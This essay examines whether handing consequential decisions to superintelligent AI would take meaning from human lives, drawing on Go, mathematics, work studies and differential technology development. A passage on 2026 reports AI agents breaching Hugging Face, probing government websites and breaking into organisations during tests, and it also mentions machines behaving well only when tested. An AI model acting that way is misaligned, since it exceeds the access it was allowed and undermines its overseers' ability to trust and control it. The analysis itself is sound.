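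In the weaker version, people would lose the most valuable kinds of achievement and their share in governing themselves, but keep love, skill and the needs that only a particular person can meet. The loss of large-scale achievement is hard to regret fully, because it would result from the end of the suffering that made such achievement possible. But people could keep their share in governing themselves without anyone having to stay ill, as long as they continued to make some of the large decisions in which no lives are at stake.

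## What happens to people who lose a consequential role

People who lost their share in governing themselves might miss it badly or hardly notice. Lederman doubts that he could adapt to a world that did not need him, while Chapman expects new meanings to replace the old ones. So far, researchers can test these predictions only on people who have lost something similar: Go champions and mathematicians whom machines have overtaken, workers who leave part of a task to AI, and people who have lost or left their jobs.

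### Go and chess after the machines won

Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo in 2016 and gave up professional Go in November 2019, when he was 36. According to CNN (2019), he told a South Korean news agency that even if he became the best player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said that losing felt as if his "entire world was collapsing". After AlphaGo, he could no longer enjoy Go, which he had seen as an art that expressed a player's personality.

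Lee had other reasons for retiring. Gizmodo mentions a dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which regulates professional Go. China Daily's *Go master Lee Sedol retires, says AI 'cannot be defeated'* (2019) reports that in March of that year, after losing a match to a human opponent, Ke Jie, he revealed that he planned to retire.

No machine had taken Lee's place, either, and he could have gone on competing against other people for the same prizes. But he had lost the belief that the best human player was the best player. His older brother, also a professional, found AlphaGo's victory shocking but still plays and now trains with AI. Lee has since founded a Go academy with about a dozen branches, designed board games and lectured about AI. His account shows that being surpassed can spoil an activity for someone who has given his life to it, but not how common this is. It would be an exaggeration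 to call his later life meaningless.

Most professionals kept playing, and several teams have used records of their games to find out whether they improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to calculate how much lower the player's chance of winning was after each move than it would have been after the program's preferred move. The quality of play had changed little in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo. Moves within familiar sequences improved by about 0.6 percentage points, and moves that began a previously unrecorded sequence improved by about 1.1.

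*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals between 2015 and 2019. Before strong Go programs became public, the average move left a player's chance of winning 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's choice would have. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Professionals may not consult a program during a match, so they must have remembered or understood something from practising with one.

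In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale suspects that professionals improved mostly by memorising the program's moves. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves of games that usually last about 240, and an earlier paper by a related group found no improvement after move 60. Early play consists largely of corner sequences that professionals learn by heart. Shin and colleagues tested for memorisation and found that moves which differed from the program's first choice improved too, but tuesdaybornwhale replies that players also know the program's second and third choices, which are often almost as good. The objection is serious because the later moves usually decide the game.

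Copying would also explain why openings have become less varied. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counted how often professionals used each standard opening pattern. For years the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of the total, but their share reached 37% after strong programs became public. The change was largest among the best players. This fits Lee's complaint that much of the awe people used to feel for originality has disappeared. However, players now spend more of their time on the later part of the game, which they cannot prepare with a program.

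Players were not asked in any of these studies whether Go still meant anything to them. The studies do show that people kept working to improve at a game that machines play far better.

The behaviour of some amateurs is more worrying. In *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, a Go teacher describes an online school whose practice league had no ratings or prizes. The teacher estimates that about half the students used AI in at least one game and that one in ten used it regularly. In interviews, these students said that they had kept artistic control and that the program helped them fulfil their own potential, although they were often playing its moves. These are one teacher's impressions, but they suggest that people can give up control of an activity and still feel in charge of it, so a survey that asked only whether they felt in charge would miss the loss.

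Machines have been better than humans at chess for longer than at Go. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he kept competing until 2005. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million members. Machines clearly did not drive people away, though the figure does not show that they helped, because many of those accounts are probably inactive and lockdowns and a popular television series brought in new players. Spectators want to see humans compete. The Go teacher says that no more than a few hundred people at a time watch the yearly computer championship.

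Go players have also found new challenges. In 2019, Lee expected to lose his first game against a South Korean program even with a two-stone head start. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that in 2026 the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo won two of three games against KataGo, a leading program, with the same head start.

This is good evidence that people can enjoy difficult activities without being the best at them. It is much weaker evidence about how people respond to losing consequential decisions, because nobody outside the game ever needed a Go player to find the right move.

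### Mathematicians in October 2026

Mathematicians are a closer comparison, since other people use their results and many mathematicians hope to discover something nobody knows. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. They contained more than 350 findings, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), although some of the manuscripts later needed correction or withdrawal.

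Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects signed responses that mathematicians sent to a blog over the next three days. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, woke on the last day of a week-long national holiday in China and found almost all the field's major open problems on OpenAI's list. Wu had expected this to happen about a year later, and wrote that "the rest of the day felt long."

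Nicholas Williams felt sad for people who like solving problems, because problem-solving ability would no longer set mathematicians apart. But he thought mathematicians still had to understand the subject and decide which conjectures were worth making. Roman Sauer was stunned to find that two of the solutions, to problems with no obvious connection, relied on a trick from his own work. He concluded that mathematicians should broaden their idea of what they do instead of retreating to whatever still seems distinctively human.

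Henry Bradford worried most about the next generation. It takes years to become good enough to contribute to mathematics, and he feared that talented young people would no longer have a reason to make the effort. This comes close to premise 4, because the training would lose some of its point if nobody needed the contribution it led to. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, thinks the release has already wiped out the research programmes of some early-career mathematicians. If so, they lost what Scripter would call ground projects, which they had only just begun.

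Henry Wilton described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries, and wrote that "the value they have is the value we have given them." The problems gave the community long-term goals and a way to measure progress. This makes mathematics sound a little like the games that Suits imagined. Wilton complains partly that the old problems were solved before mathematicians had time to agree on new ones.

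Established mathematicians did not lose their posts or salaries that week, so a fall in income cannot explain how they felt, which makes their accounts more useful than most evidence about job loss. But the people who wrote to the blog chose to do so, and were still in shock. Some of their anger was about OpenAI's conduct, such as its failure to say how it chose the problems or how often the model failed, and a secretive team of human mathematicians could have provoked the same complaint.

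Surprise explains only part of the distress. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had already signed an open letter after an earlier result, warning that the companies' rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics.

### Sharing a task with a machine

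Experiments on working with AI are small and artificial by comparison, but they let researchers control who uses the AI and how. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 participants in total. Participants did ordinary office tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a subordinate's performance review. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a second one alone.

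The AI improved people's first piece of work, but the advantage did not carry over to the second. According to Fortune (2025), their intrinsic motivation, or interest in the task itself, fell by 11% when they returned to working alone, and their boredom rose by 20%. Yet Dataconomy's *Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring* (2025) reports that they felt more in control.

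If feeling in control were enough to make work interesting, they should have found the second task more interesting. Perhaps working unaided seemed tedious after the easier task. This would be a problem for Amodei and Bostrom, who expect people to find meaning in things they do for their own sake, because a helpful machine might make those things less attractive. However, writing an email at a researcher's request matters much less to people than their life's work, and brief boredom is much less serious than a loss of meaning.

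Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, compared ways of dividing work between people and AI. They asked 285 students to write a 1,000-word story without AI one day and another with ChatGPT 3.5 the next. For the second story, they randomly assigned the students to three groups. In the first, the AI supplied the ideas, outline, draft and edits, and the students could only approve or reject its work. In the second, the students planned the story and the AI wrote it. In the third, the students worked with the AI throughout.

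The students who could only approve or reject were less satisfied than those in the other two groups. Their stories were also worse. On a seven-point scale, the change in their stories' quality from the first day to the second was 0.43 points less favourable than the change for students who worked with the AI throughout. They saved no time, since all three groups took about the same time.

Much like the minister who signs a machine's plans, these students could still refuse, but that power did not keep them satisfied. However, ChatGPT 3.5 was far weaker than the models of 2026, and some of the students may have disliked their role because the resulting stories were duller. The experiment does not show how people would feel about approving work that was plainly better than their own.

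Other studies address meaning more directly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites research in which employees found their work more meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the results. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to a moderate gain in motivation, partly because the work felt more meaningful. So using AI need not make work feel pointless, and the role people keep may matter more than whether they use AI. However, all these people still had jobs and managers who wanted the work done.

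### Unemployment and retirement

Research on people who lose their jobs altogether is much older. Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser's *Unemployment Impairs Mental Health* (2009) combined 237 studies that compared people at one time and 87 that followed them over time. Unemployed people were more distressed than employed people by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.51). If distress follows a bell curve in both groups, the average unemployed person is more distressed than about 70% of people with jobs. Among the unemployed, 34% had psychological problems, compared with 16% of the employed. The studies that followed people over time suggest that unemployment causes some of this distress, so the difference isn't only due to distressed people losing their jobs more often.

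Some of the harm comes from losing money. Paul and Moser found that unemployment did more damage in countries with weak unemployment protection. But the social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that benefit payments cannot replace everything a job provides. In the early 1930s, she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many books from the library as before. Jahoda later listed five things a job provides besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status, and regular activity.

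Marienthal is evidence that leisure does not automatically turn into learning and art. But only one of Jahoda's five benefits, shared purpose, is closely connected with making a difference. Choirs and sports clubs can provide company, activity and a reason to get up on time, and a friendly superintelligence could help organise them. So a comfortable population that lost only its consequential decisions would probably suffer less than unemployed people do.

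Retirement also ends a role, but it usually comes with a pension and other people's approval. Retired people tend to report a weaker sense of purpose than people who still work, but this comparison is misleading if people who are ill or already feel aimless retire earlier. Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021), in *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, addressed this problem in a sample of 8,113 American adults. They used the sharp rise in retirement at the ages when public pensions become available. People just past such an age should differ very little from people just short of it, except that they are more likely to have retired.

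In this analysis, retirement *increased* people's sense of purpose. The increase was mainly among people of lower socioeconomic status who left jobs they disliked. This supports Lederman's point that pessimists forget how bad most work is, and it counts against the idea that people generally need a job to have a sense of purpose.

The study is less reassuring about consequential roles, because few of the people who gained probably gave up much influence. It does not show that a mayor or a surgeon would gain as well. Retirees can also look back on decades of being useful, and other people continue to run their society after they retire.

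### When everyone loses the role

Most of the people in these studies lost something that others kept. An unemployed man may feel ashamed in front of neighbours who leave for work every morning. If every job disappeared at once, there would be no such neighbours. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, looked for this effect in German survey data by following unemployed people who reached retirement. These people had no job before or after the change, so their daily lives may have stayed much the same, but they became considerably more satisfied with life once they counted as retired. Hetschko and his colleagues think this happened because nobody expected them to work any more.

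Their result suggests that some of the pain of losing a role would disappear if everybody lost it together. But a universal loss could also be worse. A redundant trucker can look for another job, a mathematician whose problem has been solved can move to a field with problems still open, and both can vote. If machines made every important decision, people would have no comparable role to move to. The available studies might therefore overstate or understate the loss, and they don't show which error is larger.

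In a few historical cases, whole peoples have lost their say over their own affairs, mainly through conquest and colonial rule. But they also suffered violence, poverty and contempt, which the argument from meaning assumes would be absent.

On Wolf's view, people can also feel that their lives are meaningful when they aren't, like Sisyphus after his injection, and no questionnaire would reveal the mistake. The Go students made a similar mistake in real life when they felt in control of a program's moves. A contented population could have lost something valuable without noticing, and an unhappy one might just miss roles that were never as valuable as people remember.

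### A better test

A better experiment would take away people's say in large decisions while leaving their income and comfort unchanged. A government could randomly assign willing towns to three groups for ten years. Residents in the first group would decide how to spend the local budget after hearing a machine's advice. Human experts from elsewhere would decide for the second group, and the machine would decide for the third. The government would have to give every town the same amount of money and keep services equally good.

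Comparing the first two groups would show what people lose when they stop deciding. Comparing the second and third would show whether it matters if a machine or a distant official decides. Without the second group, researchers could easily mistake a dislike of machines for a loss of meaning.

The experiment would be expensive but feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group if everyone's answers were independent. That difference is less than half the gap that Paul and Moser found for distress. But people in the same town share a council and local news, so their answers will be somewhat alike. With 50 respondents per town and a correlation of 0.05 between their answers, the number required grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, to about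 1,350 people, or 27 towns, in each group.

Researchers could use Martela and Steger's questionnaire for coherence, purpose and significance, but they should also record what people do, because residents who say nothing has changed may have stopped going to meetings or starting campaigns. Asking residents who made the last big decision would also help, in case they believe it was them. The residents would still vote in national elections, so the experiment would measure only a partial loss.

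A cheaper study could start with the mathematicians. OpenAI's model solved many of the central problems in some fields and few in others, while salaries and teaching duties presumably stayed the same. Researchers could follow people in both kinds of field for several years and compare how their sense of purpose changed, what they chose to work on, and how many left. The comparison would be imperfect because mathematicians in the less affected fields may expect to be next. But it would include doctoral students who joined after October 2026, whose answers would help show whether people miss a role they never had.

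## Whether the order of technologies can be controlled and a safe path recognised

Machines may be governing whole countries before a ten-year experiment on towns ends. A delay could give researchers time to finish it. To create that delay through differential technological development, people would have to know which technologies to slow and which to speed up, succeed in changing their order, and recognise when the delay could safely end.

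### Telling protective technologies from dangerous ones

When Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002, his list of technologies "especially worth promoting" included superintelligence. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would put it on such a list today. He wonders whether people classify technologies according to their current worries. Around 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and now the reverse is true. He also questions Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence would help people defend against nanoweapons more than it would help build them. Yet Nielsen is gradually coming to think that people may need superintelligence to develop adequate defences, so he can't simply move it to the list of technologies to slow.

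Many analysts thought the missile shield that Ronald Reagan proposed to protect the United States would make nuclear war more likely, even though a shield sounds purely defensive. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each and one of them builds a shield that stops 90% of incoming missiles. If the other country attacks first with all of its missiles, 100 get through, so the shield is a poor defence. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 90% of the other country's missiles on the ground, only 100 are left to fire back, and 10 get through. In this example, the shield is much more useful to an attacker than to a victim.

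Nielsen has heard some people call brain–computer interfaces "obviously" protective and others call them "obviously" dangerous. Buterin hopes they will help people keep up with superintelligent machines, but a company or government could also use them to influence what people think. Nielsen says a lot depends on who owns the interfaces, how secure they are, and whether open-source versions exist. People would therefore have to predict what institutions will control the technology in order to classify it correctly.

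Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, quotes a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought useful and harmful techniques were so close together that it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". That seems too pessimistic about some technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, which Nielsen counts as clear cases of protection.

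Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, ask whether a technology reduces a *specific* risk, which avoids having to classify it as protective or dangerous overall. A missile shield, for example, might reduce the harm from an accidental launch but increase the risk of a deliberate attack. Someone would still have to decide which of these risks was worse.

They recommend advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Anders Sandberg explains the differences in *Differential Technology Development*, a book chapter based partly on their joint work. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself, like the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the risky technology, as seat belts do for cars. A substitute does the same job with less risk, like solar power in place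 of coal.

Differential technological development works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and his colleagues think both are sometimes possible, and *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the retitled journal version of their work, keeps these conditions. According to Sandberg, foresight is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Physicists could tell in advance that nuclear weapons would be unusually destructive because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. But Soviet military censors saw no reason to stop Pyotr Ufimtsev from publishing his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, and American engineers then used it in their stealth bomber project.

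Sandberg expects differential technological development to work least well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and superintelligence would be the most general technology.

### Safe tools that take decisions away

A government that wanted to protect people's say in large decisions would need a different list of technologies to favour from one that only wanted to prevent disasters. Suppose two accurate and secure programs advise a parliament on energy policy. One recommends a single best plan, and the other presents several for legislators to choose from. A safety inspector would approve both, but the first would encourage legislators to accept whatever it recommended.

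Rankings of AI outcomes may also overlook this difference. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) ranks outcomes by human well-being, from a single survivor, possibly in a "zoo", up to a benevolent superintelligence that does people as much good as possible. The ranking doesn't separately measure who makes the decisions, so a future in which people live as contented pets, as Buterin describes, might rank very high.

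AI safety research could reduce the danger of extinction and at the same time speed up the loss of meaning. Sandberg treats it as a very clear application of differential technology development, because people need a way to make powerful AI safe before anybody builds it. But while machines are unreliable, people have a strong reason to stay in charge. If safety research makes machines trustworthy, ministers will probably hand more decisions to them. The usual list of protective technologies may therefore not protect meaning. That risk is a bad argument for giving up safety research, because extinction would leave nobody to make decisions at all.

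Differential technological development assumes that the cure for technology is more technology, and Nielsen thinks this shifts power within a society towards people who understand and build it. Many other people have little control over technology and experience it as something done to them. If engineers and philanthropists chose all the defences, those defences might protect everyone's lives but still leave most people with less influence over how they live.

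One remedy is to define technology broadly enough to cover methods and the design of institutions as well as devices. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues see merit in this approach in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*. Under such a definition, a rule that let citizens force a vote on any machine-written plan would count as a technology. That rule might support the argument from meaning more than most of the defences on Bostrom's list would.

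### What people have managed to slow

Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) lists valuable technologies, including nuclear power, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans, that seem to have progressed far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and, as far as Grace knows, they never explicitly agreed to hold back. These examples count against the assumption, which critics of delay often make, that people always build a technology once it becomes profitable.

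Her list also shows how much harm caution can do. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, or roughly 15 million over thirty years. Nobody knows how many of those deaths a vaccine would have prevented.

In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas describes many other technologies that people delayed or gave up. Governments considered or started about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons known as "death dust". Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop better than the ones that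 never existed. Commenting online as MMMaas, he said his survey had reached about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

Many of the delays had little to do with caution. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries could explain the decline just as well. These cases suggest that the order of technologies isn't fixed, but they don't show that people can choose it.

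Chance may also matter less over a longer period. *Are technologies inevitable* presents evidence that some inventions get an early lead by luck and then keep it, but it also considers whether only a few of the many conceivable technologies are useful. If so, inventors might find them sooner or later by many routes. Sandberg discusses a similar conjecture of Bostrom's, that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively stops. The order could still matter enormously. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and earlier vaccines could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

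Bans have a mixed record. Sandberg finds that they can work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can decide and enforce. Bans on human cloning have held because very few people want it. In the 1990s, the American government failed to stop advanced encryption from spreading, largely because people could easily copy the code. None of the bans Sandberg examined was watertight, but Nielsen replies that an imperfect ban can still be useful, just as the locks on his house are useful though they would not stop a determined burglar.

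Superintelligence meets some of Sandberg's conditions but not others. It would probably need advanced chips, and Turchin and colleagues counted only about 200 chip factories worldwide. But they warn that people may already own enough computers to build it. Maas adds that restraint was easier when a project offered no profits along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. AI companies already sell their products to millions of people and compete with one another. Public dislike has probably grown since Maas wrote, judging by the polling on the Statement on Superintelligence, but profits have probably grown too.

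Competition between countries makes restraint harder. Rabitz (2025), in *A theory of international technology regulation*, argues that uncertainty and differences in countries' capacities prevent robust cooperation on new technologies. A ban also becomes less secure as more people become able to break it. If each of ten developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to build a certain machine, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 50 developers, it is about 92%.

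Sandberg points out that this reasoning favours protective technologies, because one funder can be enough to start a project. If each of 20 funders has a 10% chance of supporting a useful safeguard, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. People can also speed up a technology considerably by buying it. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, and at that rate ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of the original.

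People probably have more control over what they speed up than over what they slow down. This supports the case for vaccines more than the argument for protecting human meaning, because nobody can measure how much say a technology leaves people as simply as buyers can compare solar modules by price. A foundation could spend heavily on tools for citizens without knowing whether it had achieved anything.

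### The pauses and appeals of 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company then paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

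The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after agents probed American government websites. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

People inside the industry were also asking for a slower pace. An employee letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared in July, and Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. But CBS News and the Associated Press reported that late that month President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI.

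The pauses show that leading companies will sometimes stop profitable work when no law requires it. But they stopped because of security failures, not because people might lose their purpose or their say in society. Amodei's three measures could slow AI down, but none includes a check on whether people still make the important decisions. The Statement on Superintelligence, from the year before, is closer to the argument from meaning because it lists disempowerment as a concern.

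The pauses were also short, and OpenAI kept the power to decide when its safeguards were good enough. A delay to preserve human meaning would have to last much longer, and the people in charge would have a less obvious test.

### Why a loss of meaning is harder to detect

OpenAI can test a barrier by checking whether its agents get past it. Nielsen thinks societies are good at improving safety when a failure is immediate, obvious and harmful to the customer. The first commercial jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, had three crashes in its first year. The Comet never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Societies do much worse when harm is spread across many people, develops slowly or is difficult to measure.

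Losing a say in consequential decisions has all three of these disadvantages. A company that buys an AI adviser gets better plans immediately. Any harm to democracy falls on everybody, and no single purchase makes a noticeable difference. Customers therefore have little reason to demand an adviser that leaves more to human judgement.

The physical safety of a superintelligence would also be hard to verify, since a machine might behave well only during tests. But nearly everyone would agree that a machine that killed its users had failed, whereas people disagree about what would count as a failure to preserve meaning. Sandberg says technology is more likely to fix a problem when people can assess the results by relatively uncontroversial criteria, and he gives human enhancement as a case where they cannot. A subjectivist would ask whether people under machine rule still cared about their lives,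 while Wolf would also ask whether they were doing anything worth caring about.

Surveys could miss the loss because people adapt their standards. Before a handover, a woman might rate her influence over public life at five out of seven because she votes, attends meetings and once helped stop a motorway. Twenty years after the handover, she chooses the colour of the benches in her local park, but she may still answer five if nobody she knows has more influence. Researchers could check for this by asking her to rate the same descriptions of several fictional citizens before and after the handover. Her standard has changed if she gives a citizen who only chooses benches a two the first time and a five the second.

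The researchers could not tell from her answers alone how to interpret the change. She may have forgotten what real influence was like, which would support the delay, or she may have realised that she never needed it, which would count against it.

The harm might also appear late. People who grew up arguing about politics may keep up the habit for decades after their arguments have stopped affecting anything. Lederman expects the opposite pattern, in which older people suffer and their children adapt. To find out which pattern is right, researchers would have to follow people born after the handover well into adulthood, which would take about 30 years. A ten-year experiment in a few towns would be too short.

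By then, people might be too dependent on the machines to go back, as Kaczynski warned. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) note that a machine can gain power by carrying out so many routine tasks that the people in charge come to rely on it. An inspector who checked only whether a minister had signed the large decisions would not notice this. If nobody in the ministry could run the power grid without the machine, the minister would have the right to stop using it but no practical way to do so.

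### Evidence that could end a delay

It may be impossible to prove that people will find life meaningful under arrangements nobody has tried. Governments could ask only for evidence that people could still notice a mistake and reverse it. Sandberg writes that a simple way to undo a technology's effects clearly helps if the worry is that they are irreversible. If people could reverse their decisions, they would not need to settle what makes life meaningful before giving superintelligence a larger role.

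One test would be whether people can judge machines' plans. Testers could plant a serious flaw in 40 of 80 plans and ask a panel of citizens which ones to approve. They would have to count good plans rejected as well as flaws missed, because a panel could catch every flaw by rejecting everything. If the panel caught 30 of the 40 flaws, its true detection rate would probably be between about 60% and 86%. The testers would have to repeat this for each new generation of machines. Eventually, the real flaws in a machine's plans might be too subtle for people to plant or find, and failing the test then would be a reason to keep such machines out of government.

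Governments could also practise reversing a handover to AI. A country might run its energy planning without advanced AI for one year in every ten. If it could do so with somewhat higher bills but no blackouts, its parliament could credibly threaten to stop using the AI. If there were blackouts, people would discover their dependence while they still had time to retrain. It would also be useful to record how often people reject an AI's plan and whether anything changes when they do. If a parliament had approved the last 500 plans, the advice might be excellent, or members might no longer be reading it.

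These tests would protect people's control better than they would protect meaning itself. People could keep control and still find their lives empty, but they could then try something else.

Somebody would have to decide whether the results were good enough. AI companies would profit from ending the delay, and officials who enforced it might enjoy their power too much to give it up. People with influential jobs have more to lose from a handover and people with serious illnesses have more to lose from waiting, so both should have a part in the decision. Nielsen recommends repeated, independent evaluations from diverse sources for differential technological development in general. This seems even more useful here, because the evaluators will disagree about values as well as facts.

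The rule for combining their judgements would also matter. Suppose that there are five judges, and that in any review each has a 10% chance of approving an unsafe path and an 80% chance of approving a safe one. If they make their mistakes independently, the chances of ending the delay are:

| Approval needed | Path is unsafe | Path is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 41% | over 99.9% |
| At least three judges | 0.9% | 94% |
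| All five judges | 0.001% | 33% |

A majority rule does well in this example, but real judges would read the same reports and might consult the same machines, so they would be more likely to make the same mistake. Requiring unanimity is extremely safe, and a safe path with a one-in-three chance of approval at each review would need about three reviews on average. But if one judge believed that no arrangement could be acceptable, requiring unanimity would turn the delay into a permanent ban.

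A badly chosen condition could have the same effect. Nobody could ever satisfy a law requiring that people lose no source of meaning, because curing any major disease removes the chance to achieve something great by curing it. Grace accepts that halting work until people are confident in its safety might permanently end some systems, if those systems were unsafe by nature. A permanent ban might seem attractive to someone concerned only with meaning, since people would go on making their own decisions. But everyone whom only a superintelligence could have saved would die. The ban would probably also fail eventually if Bostrom's conjecture is right, and by then people might have stopped preparing for a handover they thought would never come.

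A fixed deadline would prevent a permanent ban, but it would end the delay whether or not people were ready. A better arrangement might be a delay that expires every five years unless parliaments publish the latest test results and vote to renew it. Each generation would then have to make this enormously consequential decision for itself. Voters might renew the delay out of habit, or let it expire in a panic because a rival country had started building. But they would at least know which tests they had failed last time and what they had been expected to do about it.
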